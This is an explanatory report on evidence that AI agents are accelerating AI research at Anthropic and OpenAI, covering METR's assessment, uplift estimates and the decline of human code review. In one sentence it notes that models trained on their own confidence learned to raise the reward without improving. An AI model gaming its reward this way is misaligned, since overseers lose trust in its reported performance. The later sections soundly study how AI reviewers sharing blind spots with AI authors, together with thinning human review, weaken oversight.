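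Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the shadow evaluations with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. But they note that Anthropic deliberately limited what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research, so tests of the public version may underestimate the capabilities available to Anthropic's staff.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI combines results from its own suite of research tasks into a single score called the Recursive Self-Improvement index. According to The Decoder, the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, 16.2 points above GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, came next, followed by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4.

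The tasks come from real AI research at OpenAI, which makes the suite more relevant than most public benchmarks. But it is internal, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks, rerun them or see how they are weighted. A rise of 16.2 points could reflect broad progress or a large jump on kernels alone. The points also don't convert to research speed at a fixed rate. A model that went from solving half the tasks to two-thirds might save a team weeks, or almost no time if the unsolved third delayed every project.

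The index shows that skill at these tasks has risen with each generation of models, but despite its name, it does not measure how much the earlier models contributed to the later ones. OpenAI said in July that Sol had helped to post-train Luna and had saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the company's safety report on the models, does not mention this.

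Despite the higher score, OpenAI concludes in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it rates all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about the two models in its August update.

### The dispute over research judgement

Researchers broadly agree that agents are good at running experiments with a clear goal but worse at deciding which experiments are worth doing. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in its models looking promising, agrees with sceptics that a large gap in judgement remains. Researchers disagree about whether that gap will close as earlier ones did.

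Anthropic thinks AI models may develop "research taste" later, just as they became good at explaining jokes and working out what another person believes after once failing at both. It also argues that AI research needs less taste than people suppose, because major new ideas come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. On this view, even if people still had to choose the direction of research, each of them could steer far more work, and progress would still accelerate.

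The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning needs quick and accurate feedback, which is available in mathematics and programming but rarely for decisions about research direction. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If so, a rising time horizon is weak evidence of better judgement about research direction.

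Kirgis and colleagues add some evidence that current models learn poorly from their own failures. In an experiment they cite, leading models played a complex board game and could write down lessons after each attempt, but they had not improved after 30 attempts. Similarly, the shadow agents received good criticism but did not change course.

The two kinds of task overlap more than this argument implies. A long project with a measurable result contains many small judgements, including which idea to test first and when to give up. Anthropic's agents made such choices in the weak-supervision project. If a developer rewards an agent for the final result, training can improve those judgements even though no verifier scores them individually. This method becomes expensive when each attempt takes weeks of computing, and it does not teach an agent which result to aim for. A developer could instead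 base the reward on an AI reviewer's verdict, which is quicker, but models trained on their own confidence or agreement soon learned to raise the reward without getting better.

The available trends suggest that AI agents' research judgement is improving. METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose within a year, Claude's suggested next steps got better within five months, and the shadow agents wrote better papers when they used more reasoning. Each trend rests on few cases, so together they are weak support for a forecast, but they are evidence against the claim that training on checkable tasks has no effect on judgement. There is no evidence yet that judgement is improving as quickly as performance on checkable tasks, and the low scores on complete research projects suggest that it started well behind.

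How much this matters to an AI company depends on how much of its progress requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know, and tests of agents alone cannot settle it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question from inside a company, but most of the key evidence is redacted. Shadow evaluations of successive models would at least show how fast their judgement is improving, but each question can be used only until the paper on it is published. The paper for one of the first two questions is already public, so the next models will need new questions, and their scores will partly depend on which questions they are given.

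## Records from inside AI companies

Only a company's own records can show whether agents have changed how fast its models improve, since tests on fixed tasks just measure what agents can do. The published figures describe four different quantities, which readers often confuse.

Activity is the amount of work going on, such as lines of code merged, tokens used or experiments started. Uplift is the ratio of what a person or team produces with AI help to what they produce without it. Research progress is the rate at which a company finds ways to get more capability out of the same training compute. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period.

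An AI company could truthfully publicize several different figures for how much agents speed up its work, depending on what it measures. Suppose a research team starts using agents and merges eight times as much code. It now tests 30 ideas a month instead of 10, three times as many. Many of the extra ideas are weak ones that the team would once have skipped, so the number that work rises only from two a month to four, which doubles research progress. The models also improve because the company adds training compute every year, and that growth has not sped up. If compute and research used to contribute equally, capabilities now improve 1.5 times as fast as before.

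### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, and people did not write all of the remainder, which includes automatically generated files.

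The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company does not reward staff for how many lines they write, so they have little reason to pad the count, though an agent may still use more lines than a person would. Many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but not all agree.

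Some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had never judged the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of output would exaggerate their value.

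Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the question's exact wording. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

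Taken literally, a fourfold uplift is a very strong claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having none but employing technical staff who do four hours' work in every hour, including their meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. A researcher who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things gets far less than a fourfold uplift.

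Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days of human work. The 76% rate is not comparable to the 46% that OpenAI's agents achieved on research tasks lasting two to four hours, because Anthropic's engineers choose what to give Claude and can guide it as it works, and another Claude model decides whether the session succeeded.

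### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In its September 2026 account of research acceleration, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures activity, and research output rises by far less if agents spend much of their time on attempts that nobody uses. People also still have to spend part of the day giving instructions and reading results.

Each OpenAI researcher also ran more experiments than before, which is closer to a measure of output. But the company's compute grew over the same period, so agents may have made experiments easier to set up without causing the increase. Separating the effects of compute and agents would require comparing teams with similar compute but different access to agents.

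OpenAI says it has also met its goal of building an automated "research intern". In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building the intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting the first goal is compatible with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, because an intern normally works on problems that someone else has chosen.

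### From eight times the code to research output

Code is only one input to research, so the value of more code depends on how much the other inputs limit a project. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what Anthropic's eightfold figure implies. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, then applied standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's work. The estimated uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in every model.

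A simple version of such a model shows why the answer is well below 8. Let c be how many times more useful code a researcher produces, m how many times more of everything else, and a the weight of coding in research. Then

uplift = cᵃ × m¹⁻ᵃ.

If everything else stays the same, so that m is 1, the uplift is:

| Weight of coding | 8 times the useful code | 4 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
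| 33% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Researchers can also spend the time that agents save on other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's week and now takes a quarter, the researcher has 1.5 times as much time for everything else. With a weight of 50%, the uplift is then the square root of 12 (8 × 1.5), or about 3.5.

The columns on the right matter because the assumption about quality is the weakest part of the argument. If an agent writes two lines where a person would have written one, eight times as much code contains only four times as much useful code. And once code takes almost no staff time to write, engineers will reasonably merge code that is barely worth having. Kwa calls the conclusion a personal opinion, says that others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

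### How far to trust staff estimates

When AI finishes a task quickly, people tend to overlook how little the task was worth. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants' median estimates were that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Their median answers to identically worded questions about value were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

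The answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR found only 3% of respondents anomalous enough to remove. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because the same person can be too optimistic in every one, and METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. In an earlier trial with early-2025 tools, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on the tasks of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's uplift, but it shows that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

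Anthropic has used staff surveys as safety evidence too. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey of how employees used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

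METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. It also pointed out that the argument left out the intermediate possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI R&D long before it can do all of that work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

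By October, Anthropic's staff were estimating much larger speedups. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The rise from 4 in March to 12 in October is not a reliable trend, because the polls in those months used different methods and an emoji vote takes little thought. METR treated the October figure as very loose evidence.

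### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far by outsiders to measure acceleration inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

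The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, though METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Brinsa writes that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

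Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The team drew on interviews and internal records as well as benchmarks, but outsiders can scrutinize little of this evidence apart from the benchmarks.

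### The capability index

The benchmark part uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so it can track progress after models have mastered the easier tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of building the index. The omission matters because a point on such a scale has no natural size. A rise from 50% to 60% on an easy benchmark and a rise from 5% to 10% on a hard one might count as equal or very different gains, depending on how difficulty is spread across the tasks. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative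 assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. METR dated each unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. However, newer internal models continued the faster trend.

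A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit well. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be a single gain, perhaps from moving to a larger family of models, and the rest would be faster growth. The exercise is informal and uses few data points, but the result is well within the range METR found.

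| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The estimate of 1.4 with all developers included is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible interpretations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them hides some of its progress. Only the first interpretation would weaken the main result.

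METR lists other possible errors in both directions. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so an ordinary recovery could look like acceleration. Its models may have improved at benchmarks in particular, and they now score close to the maximum on many of them. On the other hand, full automation may be closer than the scores suggest. All the benchmarks use tasks with checkable answers, where agents are strongest, and METR is uncertain how the scores relate to broader abilities.

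Even if the 1.9 figure is exactly right, it describes a single faster rate for the whole period since October 2025. About a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to show whether the pace is still rising.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026 (perhaps about 80%, which is a subjective guess). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

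The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI's share of the increase would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI's share would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

The interviews offer mixed evidence that AI speeds up research. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, but that with AI help they now try far more ideas. Faster coding could plausibly speed up research in this way. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

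nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then their rate also roughly doubled. Few people credited coding agents for OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

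If each company sped up only once, that explains why the leading models' rate of improvement did not quadruple, as it would have if the whole industry's pace had doubled twice. This explanation also fits the lower estimate that METR got when it included other developers, since some of them had already sped up before October 2025. METR agrees that factors other than AI played a large role at the start, but disagrees about why the faster pace has lasted. The benchmark scores can't show which view is right, because the rate would look the same whether reinforcement learning or coding agents sustained it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI.

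Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI did double the pace, it did so mostly by helping people, whose decisions still limit how fast recursive self-improvement can proceed.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

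If AI caused overall progress to double, that would imply it made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The first step separates the two reasons models improve. They get more training compute, and researchers find "compute multipliers", methods that make each unit of compute go further. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three times as much as before. If they used to contribute two units out of three, they must now contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra therefore estimates that research progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast,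 and widens this to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding multipliers takes experiment compute as well as people. In the second step, Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research progress grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed. The uplift to labour must then be the square of the previous figure, about 4 to 9.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping the same pace takes more and more effort. Cotra estimates that after several months at the higher speed, sustaining it would require a labour uplift of perhaps 10, meaning each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day. As in Redwood Research's comparison, this is more demanding than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because ten people have to coordinate and so cannot do ten times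 the work of one.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on how much weight compute is given relative to labour. With equal weights, a research speed-up of 2.5 requires a labour uplift of 6.3. The required uplift falls to 3.7 if labour has a weight of 70% and rises to 21 if it has 30%. Using METR's lower estimate of 1.4 also reduces the result. If compute and ideas contribute equally, research would have to be 1.8 times as fast, which requires a labour uplift of about 3, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

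The calculation is useful mainly for showing that the published numbers can be consistent with each other. A company could produce eight times as much code and see a large uplift for its researchers while its models improve only twice as fast. The calculation cannot show that the uplift exists, because it rests on the assumption that AI caused the acceleration.

### Bottlenecks and redacted evidence

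METR also looked for bottlenecks that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of experiment compute or sharply diminishing returns. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI really did cause a doubling while compute grew no faster than before, then compute was not yet a hard limit, though it could still become one later.

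Readers can't examine the analysis behind METR's finding because Anthropic redacted it. METR writes that Anthropic's redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of what it saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

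The reason for the redactions is credible, since a competitor would gain a lot from knowing which methods had worked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

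Readers have some reason to trust that judgement, because METR disclosed which conclusions depended on redacted evidence and acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR also has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies it studies, and it admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The public evidence, mainly the index, makes some acceleration likely, but readers largely have to trust METR on the size of AI's contribution and the absence of bottlenecks.

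### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

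In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report covering February to July that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into production and that AI made internal research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

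Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two and that Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it plausible that it did "exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the public one did not show how close to two Anthropic thought the acceleration was.

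METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should trigger before the danger is high.

Anthropic later moved closer to METR's view. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing that American companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

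The published numbers do not quite establish whether the policy's conditions are met. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within that period, the relevant ratio is below 1.9. The second condition is also ambiguous. If AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, METR's central judgement meets it. If AI has to double the pace by itself, the same judgement gives a factor of about 1.8, which is short of 2 by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

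## How checking by AI changes human scrutiny

An engineer who merges eight times as much code gives colleagues eight times as much to read. In most software teams, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and at least one other person reads it before it is merged into the shared code. The reader looks for mistakes and also learns how that part of the system now works. If an AI reviews the change instead, it can look for mistakes, but no colleague learns about the system from the review.

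The argument that human scrutiny will decline has four steps. First, a company's AI agents produce more changes than people can read. The company then has an AI reviewer check every change before people do. After some months with few visible problems, managers decide that people need to read only a sample. Finally, AI also writes the tests used to determine whether a change works, so people no longer set the standard either. Each of the company's decisions can be sensible on its own.

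The first two steps have happened. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The third step has begun in some places, as the evidence below shows. The fourth is still mostly a prediction. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, and it is investing in models that continuously test its research systems with simulated attacks. But METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations agents designed for them were useful, so people still have to write the harder tests.

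### A worked example

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and 200 of them contain a serious flaw. An AI reviewer catches 70% of the flaws, which leaves 60. If people then read every change and catch half of the remaining flaws, 30 get through. If people read a random tenth of the changes, they see 6 of the 60 flaws and catch 3, so 57 get through. If the company merges eight times as many changes and people still read a tenth, 456 get through.

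| Changes | Checking | Flaws left | Flaws left per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | People read everything, no AI review | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | AI review, people read everything | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | AI review, people read a tenth | 57 | 57 |
| 80,000 | AI review, people read a tenth | 456 | 57 |

AI review with light human sampling misses fewer flaws per change than people did alone, but the total number missed is still more than four times as high as before the company used AI. The rate per change may be the better measure for a flaw that makes a web page load slowly, but the total matters more for flaws that let wrong answers into a model's training data, because a single one could affect every later model.

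In the same example, when people read every change, they find 30 flaws that the AI reviewer missed, and when they read a tenth of the changes, they find 3. A manager who counted those finds would mistake the 90% fall for an improvement, although the number of flaws getting through had almost doubled. The manager should compare finds per change read, which is the same in both cases. But with only about three finds expected a month, the manager would take a long time to notice that the AI reviewer had got worse.

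### Shared blind spots

In the example so far, the AI reviewer's misses are random. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way and approve the result. Suppose the reviewer always misses 50 of the 200 flaws and catches 140 of the other 150. Its catch rate is still 70%, so the company has no sign of a problem.

If the company added a second AI reviewer whose misses were independent of the first one's, it would catch 70% of the remaining 60 flaws and leave 18. Another copy of the same model would leave about 51. A third copy would find almost nothing more, so only people or a different kind of check could find the rest.

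The AI reviewer's catch rate may also be lower than the company thinks if the company measured it on code written by people. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the flaws in code from a model similar to itself, it misses 120 out of 200. After people read a tenth of the changes, 114 flaws remain, or 912 at eight times the volume.

It is unclear how many blind spots AI authors and AI reviewers share in practice. Models in the self-training experiments could often filter their own answers usefully, so models can catch some of their own mistakes. In the shadow evaluations, a copy of the agent's model also recommended none of the agent's papers. But larger models in the self-training experiments made errors that were harder for a given verifier to detect, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine's proof-writing agent beat a human-engineered one only when the system's own grader was on the panel. Chan and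 colleagues also warn that current methods of detecting errors may work better on human mistakes than on AI ones. A reviewer model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the author, but perhaps still some, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### A software company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of the first three steps comes from a company that does not build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and the company gave staff AI tools without usage limits. It reached the goal in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of changes,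 according to the company's own labels.

The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The company handled the extra volume mainly by giving more of the review to AI:

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
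| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

These shares fell even though people did more reviewing in total. Combined with the growth in volume, the shares imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. The company's records can't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading or a glance.

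He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, because these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. A flat rate of reversals could also lead managers to check less. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after AI review.

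Human scrutiny per change fell because there were too many changes of every kind. The decline does not seem to come from people reviewing AI-written code less carefully. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

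He and colleagues studied one company, where conditions were unusually favourable to AI, so they treat the effects they measured as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company makes customer support products for businesses. An AI company might review changes to its training code more strictly, because an undetected flaw could do far more damage, but it also has more reason to hurry.

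### Open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers the code of public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share reviewed by a human stayed at around 80%. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

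The number of human comments per line fell much further, to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for those with it. The amount of code nearly tripled, so people were still writing about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more. Cleaner code could explain part of the fall, but the fall fits He and colleagues' finding that reviewers approved more and commented on a smaller share.

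Scrutiny was lowest for the 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, usually with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these changes, down from about half in early 2024. Part of the drop reflects a change in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40% in a fixed set of projects.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes across GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. People often gave the agent further instructions instead of independently assessing its code, so a count of human comments can overstate how much people checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these changes, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with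 less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes made without AI. A bug would do little harm in many public projects, so these rates are a poor guide to practice inside AI companies.

AI review does not seem to relieve people of the extra volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether AI comments on those changes were valid, which is a new task. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI review because they have too much to read, but the study found no evidence that it solves this problem.

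### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past bugs and estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind incidents on the company's claude.ai service before they reached users. Skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer would have added substantially to human review.

A third is also well below the 70% in the worked example. At that rate, 133 of the 200 flaws would get past the AI reviewer, and people who read a tenth of the changes would leave 127, compared with 100 if people read everything without AI. With these assumptions, an AI reviewer has to catch about 47% of flaws before a company can cut human reading to a tenth without letting more through. Claude might catch more than a third of typical flaws, because the bugs that caused incidents had already escaped every other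 check and were probably harder to find than average.

The test also differs from Claude's present job. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching what its engineers missed, so the test mainly measures how well Claude finds human mistakes. Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, so its ability to find its own mistakes matters most.

Some staff at AI companies say they no longer read much code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people had no choice but to have one AI model read another's output, and that this was a recent change. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption and places Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and people "monitor by exception".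 These are individual remarks, and people who post about how much they delegate may not be typical.

Informal scrutiny may be declining too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance has dropped in 2026 and that one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. The company counts this as progress, and it does remove a delay, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment may also notice that it tests the wrong thing.

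### Falling corrections and AI judges

Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. The simplest explanation is that Claude makes fewer mistakes, but corrections would also fall if staff checked its work less closely. Bodkin and colleagues add that the intervention rate does not distinguish people who understand the code from those who just ask for another attempt when something fails.

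OpenAI's figures show that people still often steer AI agents. Over about six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so somebody was watching those tasks. Agents working alone would have completed fewer tasks of this length, although some interventions may have been unnecessary.

At both companies, an AI model also produced the success figures. Anthropic's Claude judge counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no correction, and OpenAI's AI classifier left out tasks whose result was uncertain. If an engineer overlooks a flaw and moves on, an AI judge reading the session may well record a success. Measured success could then rise as engineers scrutinize the work less, even if its quality stayed the same. Each company could check for this by having people grade a random sample of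 sessions in depth.

### How AI could improve scrutiny

There are good reasons to think AI will improve oversight. An AI reviewer that reads every change can find problems that tired or hurried people miss, as Anthropic's test suggests. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive logs, written reasoning and records of internal activity, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which staff would not accept for themselves. And if agents take over routine coding, researchers have more time for oversight, though a company may prefer that they spend it making models more capable.

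Better tools can also help a smaller group of people understand more. Chan and colleagues compare AI to high-level programming languages, which let people build far more complex software than they could by writing processor instructions directly. Few programmers now read those instructions, yet their programs still behave roughly as intended.

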